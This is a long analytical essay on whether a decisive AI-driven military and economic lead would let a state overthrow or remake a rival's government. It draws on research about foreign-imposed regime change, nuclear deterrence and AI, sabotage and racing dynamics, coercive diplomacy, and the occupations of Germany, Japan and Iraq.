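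| Condition | Cases | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population needed help: yes | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Population needed help: partly | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Population needed help: no | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Threat: shared fear of an outside power | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Threat: from groups inside the country | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Threat: none | 11 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Promise to leave: credible | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
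| Promise to leave: partly credible | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Promise to leave: not credible | 12 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The presence of an outside threat separates successful occupations from failed ones most sharply, and an occupier can do little to create one. In the successful cases after 1945, the threat was usually the Soviet Union. John McCloy, who governed the American zone of Germany, recalled that the Americans could do no wrong in Berlin, where people feared the Russians most, but met criticism farther away.

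The three conditions are hard to tell apart because there are just 24 cases, and six of the successes come from the same period. The occupations of the late 1940s also differed from the others in size, funding and the completeness of the victory. Edelstein admits that all three conditions are partly results of success, since an occupation that goes well makes people readier to accept it as necessary, to see a common outside threat and to believe the occupier's promises. Some of his verdicts are also debatable. He counts the Western occupation of Austria as a success and the Soviet one as a failure, though both ended in the same neutral, democratic country.

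He leaves out the Soviet Union's control of Central and Eastern Europe after 1945 because, he says, it is hard to tell when, before 1989, those occupations ended. Yet Moscow did roughly what the AI claim describes when it remade the political systems of several countries there and kept them in place for four decades. Adding those cases would raise the success rate, at least for an occupier willing to stay and use force.

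Marcum's doctoral thesis, *To Dictate the Peace* (2015), is broader in scope and more optimistic about what power can achieve. It covers 137 occupations that followed wars between states from 1815 to 2003. Marcum starts from the same problem as Downes: local elites resist the occupier because they face serious consequences at home for doing what it wants. But Marcum argues that an occupier can overcome this by dictating, which means leaving elites only the choice to accept or refuse its terms. Politicians who are only mildly opposed then give in, and the occupier learns which ones never will. On this account, American officials in Japan dictated the new constitution, a harsh economic programme and rearmament despite resistance from Japanese politicians.

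Marcum uses France in 1815 to challenge the emphasis on shared threats. No outside power threatened the occupation, the occupying army avoided coercive methods, and the allies did not trust the restored king, Louis XVIII, to keep their terms. France complied anyway. Edelstein can answer that France needed help and that the allies' promise to leave was credible, since four powers shared the occupation. One case cannot decide between them. But if Marcum is right, a strong enough occupier can make the local elite bear the burden of competing principals, so the problem is not a fixed barrier.

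### Would these countries have failed anyway?

Every statistic so far faces the selection effect. Imagine 500 countries, of which 100 are fragile and 400 stable. In any decade, 40 per cent of the fragile countries and 5 per cent of the stable ones have a civil war. Suppose interveners overthrow the governments of 50 fragile countries, and this does not change their risk of civil war. Twenty of those 50 countries, or 40 per cent, will have a civil war. Among the 450 other countries, 20 of the 50 fragile ones and 20 of the 400 stable ones will have a civil war, or 9 per cent overall. Regime change will appear to more than quadruple the risk of civil war, even though it had no effect.

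Comparing the 50 targets only with the 50 fragile countries that nobody attacked removes the illusion, because both groups have a rate of 40 per cent. This method is called matching, and Downes uses it alongside statistical adjustment for background factors. Matching works only on traits that researchers can measure. If interveners tend to strike when they see a regime starting to weaken, and no index records that weakness, the targets will still look worse than their matches.

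Downes therefore also compares successful regime changes with failed attempts. In both groups, a foreign state wanted to remove the government, so the comparison accounts for whatever attracted the intervener. But attempts do not fail at random. A government that survives one may have a stronger army and police, which would also make civil war less likely.

No study of this kind can fully rule out selection, because invasions don't happen at random. If selection explained everything, we would expect the civil wars to look like the conflicts these countries already had. But the fighters in Cambodia were the army and leaders that the invasion had just driven from power, which is evidence that the invasion shaped the war. It does not prove that Cambodia would otherwise have been at peace, and the Khmer Rouge had killed well over a million people before Vietnam arrived.

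A reply to Downes in Boston Review objected that critics of regime change must show that leaving the regime in place would have been better, as well as that regime change works badly. Averages for civil war and coups do not settle whether leaving it in place would have been better.

### The finding that imposed regime change keeps the peace

The main contrary result is in *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008), which studied every period of peace that followed a cease-fire between states from 1914 to 2001. It found that peace lasted longer when the war had ended in foreign-imposed regime change. The effect faded with time if the victor had installed a puppet but not if it had installed a democracy. The strength of the cease-fire agreement made almost no difference. Reiter adds that imposing a new government kept the peace more reliably than sending peacekeepers.

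This seems to contradict Downes and O'Rourke because the two studies compared different cases. Lo and colleagues looked only at states that had just fought each other, and compared wars in which the victor changed the enemy's government with wars that ended in any other way. Downes and O'Rourke included many overthrows that involved no war between the two states, such as when marines removed a Caribbean president, and their comparison included pairs of countries that had no quarrel. It is easier to improve relations with a recent enemy than with a small neighbour that was never likely to attack.

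The two studies also measured different outcomes. Lo and colleagues measured how long peace lasted before the two sides went back to war. Downes and O'Rourke counted militarised disputes, which include threats and small clashes, over a fixed ten years. A defeated country might repeatedly quarrel with its former patron without starting another war. The studies also cover different periods, and one that begins in 1914 gives more weight to the Second World War, with its unusually complete victories and lasting peace.

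The victories may explain part of the longer peace. A state can usually impose a government only after it has crushed its enemy, and a crushed enemy may stay quiet whoever governs it. The result held when Lo and colleagues accounted for changes in the balance of power after the war, among other factors, but these measures may not capture the full difference between a total defeat and a narrow one.

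Reiter accepts the evidence for both longer peace abroad and a greater risk of civil war at home. The two are consistent, because an invasion that breaks a state's army and administration leaves it unable to attack its neighbours or keep order. He wrote in 2011 that Afghanistan and Iraq gave the United States plenty of trouble but that neither would attack a neighbour any time soon.

In the exchange *Reconsidering the Outcomes of Foreign-Imposed Regime Change* (Su, Downes and O'Rourke, 2018), Ruolin Su objected that interveners may want to weaken a rival more than to befriend the target. American aid to Afghan rebels from 1979 to 1989 helped to trap the Soviet army in a long and costly stalemate, and for that purpose it did not matter whether Afghanistan was later friendly to Washington. Replying to Downes in The Dish's *Regime Change Rarely Works* (2011), the political scientist James Fearon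 likewise questioned whether American leaders fail to foresee civil wars and disobedient clients. If leaders knowingly accept those outcomes, a high rate of civil war does not show that they failed by their own standards.

The evidence best supports the limited claim that foreign victors can often stop a defeated state from being a military threat, but have much more trouble establishing a government that is stable, obedient and able to survive without them. This research offers little to discourage a state that wants only to disable its rival.

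### Why a larger military lead might not help

Downes holds that "the downsides of regime change are built into the enterprise itself". He argues that states cannot fully avoid them with more resources or cleverer planning. Greater firepower would only have shortened the American victories in Afghanistan and Iraq, which were already quick. Edelstein similarly concluded his 2004 article by arguing that American superiority was so great that winning the peace would remain much harder than winning the war.

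Superiority could even make matters worse, because each of Edelstein's conditions becomes harder to meet as the victor's lead grows. He did not discuss AI, so this is an inference from his argument. People who need help to rebuild have usually lived through a devastating war, but the bloodless victories in some AI scenarios would leave cities, factories and national pride intact. The Second World War had barely touched Korea, whose people wanted independence after decades of Japanese rule, and the American occupation that began in 1945 met far more resistance there than in ruined Japan. A shared fear of a dangerous outside power would also be less likely, since a state with a decisive strategic advantage would by definition dominate all the others. Finally, a promise to leave is credible only if breaking it would harm the occupier. Edelstein doubts that even an ordinary great power can bind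 itself in this way, and a dominant one would face almost no consequences for staying.

Military strength does not resolve the imposed leader's bind either, because the public still wants what it wanted before. A patron that can crush any revolt protects its client from being overthrown but also gives the client less reason to win support at home.

This reasoning is weakest where it depends on cost. Downes says interventions fail partly because interveners "lack the will or commitment to remain indefinitely", which encourages their opponents to fight on. Lake's second way out, supporting a loyal government for ever, failed in Afghanistan because Washington stopped paying. Lake's institute estimates that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost nearly $5 trillion and that 2.7 million American service members were sent to fight them. A state that AI had made many times richer might easily afford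 such a bill, and its opponents could no longer hope to outlast it.

Of the occupations Edelstein lists, Britain's in Egypt comes closest to one that the occupier never had to end. British gunships opened fire on Alexandria in 1882. By one count, the British government announced its intention to withdraw nearly 120 times over the next 25 years, and the last troops left in the 1950s. The historian Niall Ferguson calls the occupation a success because it protected the Suez Canal and, in his view, improved Egyptian lives. Edelstein calls it a failure because it was long and expensive and fed the nationalism that eventually drove Britain out. Cheaper control would remove his objection to the expense, but it would not have given Britain an Egyptian government that could stay friendly without British troops in the country.

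## Whether an AI lead could overcome a nuclear-armed rival

None of the governments that fell in Downes's 120 cases had nuclear weapons. The rivals that writers on AI usually have in mind are China, which has hundreds of warheads, and Russia, which has thousands. Many specialists in nuclear strategy therefore think an AI lead would not let a state reshape such a rival's political system, whether or not occupation or imposed leaders could work, because no state will try to overthrow a government that can destroy its cities in return.

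### Why retaliation protects a government

A nuclear-armed state deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. To protect its weapons, it hides them, buries them or keeps them moving. The United States uses silos, bombers and submarines, Russia and China use these as well as missiles carried on trucks, and Britain relies on submarines alone. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of its rival's weapons almost at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". Otherwise, it would have to stop the order to retaliate from getting through or shoot down whatever its rival launched.

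In March 2026 Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed AI and deterrence on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Winter-Levy drew on the nuclear theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, who argued that the side willing to run the higher risk tends to win a contest between nuclear powers, even if it is poorer and weaker. A government will run the highest risks for its own survival, so nuclear weapons are best suited to resisting demands for a new political system.

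Winter-Levy gives the examples of Russia, whose economy he puts at about a fifteenth the size of America's, and North Korea, whose output is a thousandth of the combined output of the United States and South Korea. The United States has had little success in making either country give up what it cares about most. The gap with North Korea is already ten times the hundredfold gap that Sytsma uses to mark decisive economic advantage.

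### How AI might weaken a nuclear deterrent

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find, because seawater blocks radar and modern boats make very little noise. AI might detect their faint traces by combining data from many kinds of sensors. In a scenario from OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress at its earlier pace before 2040, while the United States was still bringing its next class of submarines into service.

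Winter-Levy doubts that data analysis can overcome the physical difficulty of finding submarines. The search area is vast, sensors in hostile waters would be vulnerable to sabotage, and decoys can imitate a submarine's sound. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could be ruinous. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but never good enough for a first strike that would destroy the whole Soviet nuclear arsenal. AI could help more with finding missile trucks, since intelligence agencies already collect more images than their analysts can examine. But a defender can respond cheaply by putting nets over roads, using dummy vehicles and driving faster.

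Missile defence is largely a question of cost. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the opposing case. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker can outbuild the defender. But if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender could outbuild the attacker. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would also make large fleets of surveillance satellites affordable.

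The argument for a tenfold cost reduction is stronger than the evidence for it. At the two American launch companies Pimpale examines, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, the cost of building and launching rockets would also have to fall by a factor of three to five. Pimpale expects much of that cost to shrink too, because engineers do part of the work and because the price of many components mostly reflects research and testing. A tenfold reduction is possible, but AI would have to change manufacturing as well as design.

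Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack on the networks that carry launch orders the most plausible route, and also the hardest to assess. These networks are among a state's best-protected systems, and they have backups that run on different software. An intruder would have to stay inside them undetected for a long time and could not rehearse on the real target. Even cutting the networks might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Pimpale thinks outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely, but expects AI to find flaws that attackers could use to confuse or delay them.

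All of this would have to work on the first attempt. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. About three should survive, and the attacker has only a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent, the chance that at least one survives is about one in four. The real chances would not be independent, because a flaw in the method for finding submarines would spare many warheads at once.

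How well AI would have to work depends on the damage a leader will accept. Most academic specialists think that if even a tenth of Russia's arsenal survived, the result would be so terrible that destroying the rest would hardly matter. American policy has long leaned towards "damage limitation", which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who thinks this way wouldn't need AI to be perfect. Such a leader might accept the loss of two cities to limit a war that had already begun, but would have much less reason to accept it to choose China's form of government.

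Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, finds it almost impossible to imagine rational policymakers attempting a disarming strike. This conclusion assumes that nuclear weapons will remain easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, which Pimpale disputes. The disagreement is mainly about whether rivals can adapt as fast as the leader improves. If they can, decoys and extra missiles should preserve deterrence, though the result would be an arms race. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a jump in AI from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months could change the calculation. Winter-Levy added that a rival would see sensors filling the oceans or vast missile defences under construction, but might not notice that AI had suddenly become better at reading intelligence the leader already had. Armed forces would still need time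 to test such a system and trust it.

### How large the leads are now

The United States leads China by a wide margin in AI computing power but only narrowly in the quality of its models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The group expects Huawei's chips in 2026 to provide less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia's.

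By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of only seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by more than 14. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives Stanford University's estimate that the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. A gap in scores is a poor guide to how long it will take to close, so the lag in months better indicates how much time a leader has.

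Chinese laboratories keep up with so much less computing power partly because ideas spread and chips are smuggled. Some developers publish their models for anyone to run, and since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best private models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. In April 2026 a House of Representatives committee held a hearing on what it called China's campaign to steal America's AI edge.

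Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said at that hearing that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to put AI to practical use. If so, the United States and China have somewhat different goals, and a lag measured in months may overstate how far behind China is in the uses it cares about. That focus might also make Beijing slow to notice a sudden American breakthrough.

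A lead of seven or eight months would have to widen to matter, because the projects Pimpale describes would take years to build. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing power could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. The United States already has about seven times China's AI computing power, which has so far produced a lead of only months. But if AI systems take over the research, and their number depends on how many chips a country has, the computing gap could matter more than it has so far.

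### Sabotage and the race

A rival that expected the lead to widen would have a reason to act first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this incentive. It argues that no great power would let another gain a "strategic monopoly", a lead that would upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the holder's will. A threatened power would sabotage the project first, and since every side knows this, none should try to gain such a lead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

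The sabotage would start quietly and escalate only if it failed. Spies would learn what a project was doing, and insiders or hackers would then spoil its training data or make its chips fail more often. Next, the rival would openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre for protection could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe this stand-off already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to agree on what each step means, build large data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs a chatbot.

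In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that the arrangement would last. It depends on states being able to see and damage one another's projects. Both are probably easy while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists yet weak enough to let in rival governments. They think the risk of war in such a world is high.

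MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence because a saboteur must judge when ordinary AI progress has become a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear power threatens to punish an attack that everyone would recognise. Sabotage could start a war over nothing if it came too early and would achieve little if it came too late. A successful attack on one data centre might also cause only a short delay. Five American companies held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, spread over many sites, and their researchers would still know how to train the next model.

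Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that racing is dangerous. Advocates assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. The paper argues that such an advantage would require undermining nuclear deterrents suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. Any nuclear power that saw such a project under way would therefore consider its survival at risk and might attack, perhaps with cyber weapons or a limited strike it hoped would not escalate. The project could avoid this only if its rivals did not know how important it was, could not see it, or thought they could win the race themselves. Even a project that escaped attack might lose control of its AI, or give whoever controlled the AI enough power to end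 democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which restraint is the better choice for a state that trusts its rival to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, but illustrate it with simple scores. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. If the dangers of racing reduced the value of racing alone to 2.5, restraint would become the better choice, but only for a state more than 80 per cent sure that its rival would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman therefore put their hopes in inspection and verification.

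Their argument is strongest against people who want to race because they expect a sudden, decisive lead. Such a lead promises the most control over a rival, but it also gives the rival the most reason to strike first. The argument has less force against those who expect slower gains. Pruet and colleagues observe that if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker side would lose more by attacking than by waiting. A trailing power would then probably not attack, but the leader also could not dictate its rival's political system.

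### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

The American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, is one close historical parallel to a decisive military lead over a great power. During those four years Moscow tightened its control of Eastern Europe. Poland's communists rigged the election of January 1947, Romania's king abdicated under pressure that December, and the Communist Party took over in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

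In September 1945 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to London to negotiate the postwar settlement, hoping the atomic bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating. He wanted changes in the governments of Romania and Bulgaria. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and conceded nothing. In December Byrnes settled for a promise to add two opposition ministers to each government, which did not change who held power.

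The American nuclear monopoly brought so little partly because it was weaker than it looked. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and that a team of 39 men needed about two days to assemble each one. The Soviet Union also had its army in Eastern Europe, while American forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to fewer than two million by 1947. Bombing Russian cities, however heavily, would not have installed a different government in Warsaw.

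American leaders were also unwilling to strike. Winter-Levy says they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor, and they thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, President Harry Truman told advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the air force's plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. They did not think the bombing alone would make Moscow surrender or "destroy the roots of Communism", and warned that it could unite the population behind its rulers.

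A state with a decisive AI lead might not share all of these weaknesses. It could have as many weapons as it wanted, and its autonomous forces might be able to drive an army out of occupied territory, which bombs could not do. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore weak evidence about what overwhelming superiority can achieve, but better evidence about what happens when the leader is reluctant to use its advantage and its rival expects to catch up. The Soviet Union caught up sooner than American intelligence expected, helped by spies who had passed on the design of an American bomb.

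### Whether superiority makes threats work

A state with an AI lead might still get its way without war if weaker governments gave in to its threats. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied such threats in a 2013 article and later in their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). They examined 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour. Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, and threats by other states about 32 per cent. They found no significant effect of nuclear weapons on whether threats succeeded after accounting for other differences between the cases.

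Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by what makes a threat believable. A demand works best when the state making it could take what it wants, or could punish a refusal without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at seizing anything intact, and a state that used them to win an ordinary dispute would suffer serious political consequences. AI weapons might be different, because drones that could occupy a building or kill one official could be used with less harm to the state using them, which would make threats to use them more believable. To that extent, the finding applies more to nuclear superiority than to AI superiority.

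Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, reached a different result in an article published the same year. He studied 20 crises from 1945 to 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and counted each pair of opponents once from each side, for 52 observations. States with the larger arsenal achieved their main goals in a little over half of their cases, compared with about one in six for states with the smaller arsenal. Kroenig argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, which is the reasoning behind damage limitation.

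The two results conflict less than they seem to. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change, and most of their cases involve at least one state without nuclear weapons. Kroenig counts any crisis, so a state could win just by stopping its opponent from getting something. His sample is also small, and his observations overlap because each confrontation appears twice and some crises supply several pairs of states. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which he counts as an American victory, the Soviet Union removed its missiles, but President John Kennedy promised in return not to invade Cuba. The United States had tried to overthrow Cuba's government the year before, and it got the missiles removed partly by giving up that aim. No winner in Kroenig's crises chose the loser's government.

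In *Toppling Foreign Governments* (2019), Melissa Willard-Foster examines 133 regime changes over two centuries and attributes weak leaders' defiance of much stronger states mostly to domestic politics. A leader with strong opponents at home may lose power by giving in to foreigners, so resistance can be the safer choice even when defeat looks likely. Those opponents also make the leader look easier to replace, since the stronger state can back them instead of bargaining. A leader who is secure at home can make concessions more safely and would be harder to overthrow.

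On this account, an AI superpower facing a firmly established government in Beijing would be more likely to seek policy concessions than regime change. If it demanded a new political system anyway, China's leaders would have nothing to bargain for. Sechser argues in a 2010 article that very strong states have trouble making threats work because their targets expect more demands to follow. A decisive AI lead would make that fear worse, and leaders who expect to lose everything have the least reason to hold back their nuclear weapons.

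No foreign state has replaced the government of a nuclear-armed country by force. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, but neither was trying to install a new government. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

The record suggests that nuclear weapons deter foreign attempts to overthrow a government, but only ten countries have ever built them, and most were too strong to be likely targets anyway. North Korea is the best test because it is poor and isolated, but its government had already survived for more than half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006, protected by China and by the artillery it could fire at Seoul. Nuclear weapons have not protected governments from their own people. The Soviet Union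 had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991, after its rulers lost support across the republics.

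## Why occupation changed Germany and Japan more than Iraq

If an AI lead did overcome a rival's nuclear weapons, the winner would be in charge of a defeated country whose political system it wanted to change, as the United States has been several times. Carnegie Endowment (2004) looked at 14 countries where American forces had intervened and found that democracy stayed at a high level afterwards in only three: Japan, West Germany and Panama.

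Some writers credit successes like those in Germany and Japan to the occupier, which sent enough troops and money and stayed long enough. Others credit the occupied country, which already had an industrial economy, a cohesive population and some experience of elections. The disagreement matters for AI because a state with a great lead could commit almost any amount of effort, but could not change the conditions its rival started with.

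### Germany: rebuilding from the village council up

Germany's armed forces surrendered unconditionally in May 1945. A month later the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union announced that they had taken supreme authority over the country, which no longer had a government. Each ran one zone of the country and one sector of Berlin.

Denazification, the removal of Nazis from public life, was severe at first. In the American zone, anyone who held or wanted a responsible job had to answer 131 questions about past work and memberships, and the army dismissed people by category until it ran short of administrators. In March 1946 the Americans handed the task to German tribunals, which placed each defendant in one of five groups, from major offenders to the exonerated. About 13 million people registered, and about 950,000 cases reached a tribunal. The tribunals classed half of those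 cases as "followers" and fewer than 2,000 as major offenders.

Most of the Germans who lost their posts in denazification got them back. In 1951 the West German parliament gave the majority of dismissed officials a right to return to public employment, and the historian Tony Judt notes that 94 per cent of Bavaria's judges and prosecutors that year were former Nazis. The Nazi Party never returned. The Allies had abolished it and tried its surviving leaders, and its former members found they could have careers without it.

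The Americans restored self-government starting at the local level. Villages and small towns in their zone elected councils in January 1946, and by the end of that year the states had constitutions and parliaments. In July 1948 the three Western military governors told the state leaders to call an assembly to write a national constitution. They required it to be democratic and federal and to protect individual rights, but German politicians wrote the text. Many of them had served in the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933. The drafters feared making the country's division permanent, so they called the document a Basic Law rather than a constitution. It took effect in May 1949, and the Allies kept final authority over foreign policy and disarmament until 1955.

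West Germans elected a national parliament in August 1949, about 52 months after Hitler's fall. In *America's Role in Nation-Building*, a RAND study of seven American-led operations, Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues (2003) think the long preparation gave political parties and a free press time to form. They think Bosnia's early national elections, held in 1996, instead strengthened the nationalist parties that had caused the war.

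### Japan: ruling through the old government

Japan still had a government when it surrendered in August 1945, and the Americans ruled through it. General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied supreme commander, gave instructions to Japanese ministries, and their officials carried them out. American troops had expected fanatical resistance, but according to *WDR 2011 Case Note Japanese State Building*, a paper for the World Bank's *World Development Report*, they found orderly soldiers and civilians. The demobilisation of millions of soldiers went smoothly.

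MacArthur kept Emperor Hirohito on the throne. In January 1946 he warned Washington that trying the emperor as a war criminal might provoke so much resistance that the occupation would need at least a million troops. The occupation barred about 200,000 people from public life, about four in five of them military officers and only about one in a hundred career officials. It broke up the Home Ministry, which had controlled the police, but left most of the civil service alone. The purge did not last. Nobusuke Kishi, a wartime minister whom the Americans had held as a suspected war criminal, became prime minister in 1957.

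The Americans imposed Japan's new constitution more directly than any other reform. In February 1946 a newspaper published a draft from the Japanese government's own committee that left the emperor's powers almost intact. MacArthur told his staff to write another. About two dozen Americans finished it in roughly a week, making the emperor a symbol of the state, renouncing war and giving women equal rights. Courtney Whitney, the general in charge of the drafting, presented it to astonished Japanese ministers and indicated that accepting it would make the emperor's position safer. Parliament debated the text for months, amended parts of it and passed it with only a handful of votes against. It took effect in May 1947.

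Marcum's account of this episode as dictation is fair, but the constitution also had Japanese precedents. The Americans had read a proposal by a private group of Japanese scholars, and in the 1920s Japan had party governments and gave all adult men the vote. The constitution outlived the occupation, which ended in April 1952. Elkins and Ginsburg, who study why some occupation constitutions endure, noted that it was set to pass the longest period the United States had gone without an amendment, 61 years.

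Monten (2014) compares Japan with Iraq and Afghanistan in *Intervention and State-Building* and concludes that the United States has been better at preserving a state's capacity than at building it. Japan supports this well, because MacArthur changed who held power and the rules they governed by, while the people who collected taxes and ran schools kept their jobs.

### Iraq: dismantling the state before replacing it

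American troops took Baghdad on 9 April 2003. Paul Bremer arrived on 12 May to run the occupation authority, and four days later he issued his first order, on "de-Baathification". It barred the top four ranks of the Baath party, through which Saddam had ruled, from any government job. It also removed party members from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities and hospitals. Tens of thousands of people lost their posts, including many teachers. The second order, on 23 May, dissolved the defence ministry, the intelligence services and the armed forces, which had about 385,000 members.

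The Iraqi army had already scattered, as Downes says, but in March President George W. Bush had approved a plan to recall part of it for reconstruction work. American officers were discussing the plan with Iraqi officers when Bremer's order arrived.

Bremer's orders resembled the early, severe phase of denazification, but he lacked the large occupying force and captured army that had made it safe in Germany. *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004* (Peic and Reiter, 2010) found that foreign overthrows led to civil war almost only when they followed a war between states and changed institutions as well as leaders. Iraq met both conditions. Germany and Japan also met them but had no civil war, and the study describes the conditions as virtually necessary but not sufficient.

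The occupiers also knew little about Iraq. *The Fatal Conceit of Foreign Intervention* (Owens, 2026) draws on interviews by the American inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction. A Pentagon official recalled that plans for repairing Iraqi ministries never went beyond a PowerPoint briefing and rough guesses. Fuad Hussein, a Kurdish politician, said the Americans had wanted complete control of the oil, interior and defence ministries without understanding the culture, which led to chaos. Dov Zakheim, then the Pentagon's chief financial officer, recalled that projects usually worked when the Americans consulted Iraqis and failed when they did not. Owens, an economist in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek, sees this lack of local knowledge as a limit on all central planning. After 1945, German and Japanese officials supplied the occupiers with such knowledge.

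Iraqis also refused to let the occupier write their constitution. In June 2003 Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the country's most senior Shia cleric, ruled that only elected Iraqis could draft one. Washington gave way and moved to elections, but most Sunni Arabs, the minority that had dominated Saddam's state, boycotted the January 2005 vote, so Shia and Kurdish parties controlled the drafting. In the October 2005 referendum, 79 per cent of voters approved the text. A two-thirds vote against it in any three provinces would have blocked it. Two mostly Sunni provinces rejected it by that margin, and in a third, Nineveh, about 55 per cent voted against it.

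By then, an insurgency had been going on for two years. After militants bombed a major Shia shrine in Samarra in February 2006, it grew into a civil war between Sunni and Shia groups. American reinforcements and an alliance with Sunni tribes reduced the killing from 2007, and American troops left at the end of 2011. In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State, whose commanders included former officers of Saddam's army, captured Mosul, and American troops returned.

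Iraq's political system in 2026 is a weak parliamentary democracy. In November 2025 voters elected the sixth parliament under the 2005 constitution. By custom the prime minister is a Shia Arab, the president a Kurd and the speaker of parliament a Sunni Arab, and the parties divide up the ministries, with their jobs and budgets. In *The Trouble With Regime Change*, Haass (2026), a former American official, calls Iraq "a functioning country with distinguishable democratic features", though he thinks the result came nowhere near justifying the cost.

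How much Iraq's political system changed depends on the measure. Owens reports that the Freedom House and Economist Intelligence Unit indexes show little change in political freedom since Saddam fell, after the United States spent about $1.8 trillion on operations in Iraq and Syria between 2003 and 2023. The Polity index, which looks mainly at how a country chooses and limits its rulers, rose from −9 under Saddam to 6 by 2014. Iraqis can now vote a government out, but they still have good reason to fear militias and corrupt officials. Of the outcomes in the AI claim, the United States achieved institutional change in Iraq but not durable control.

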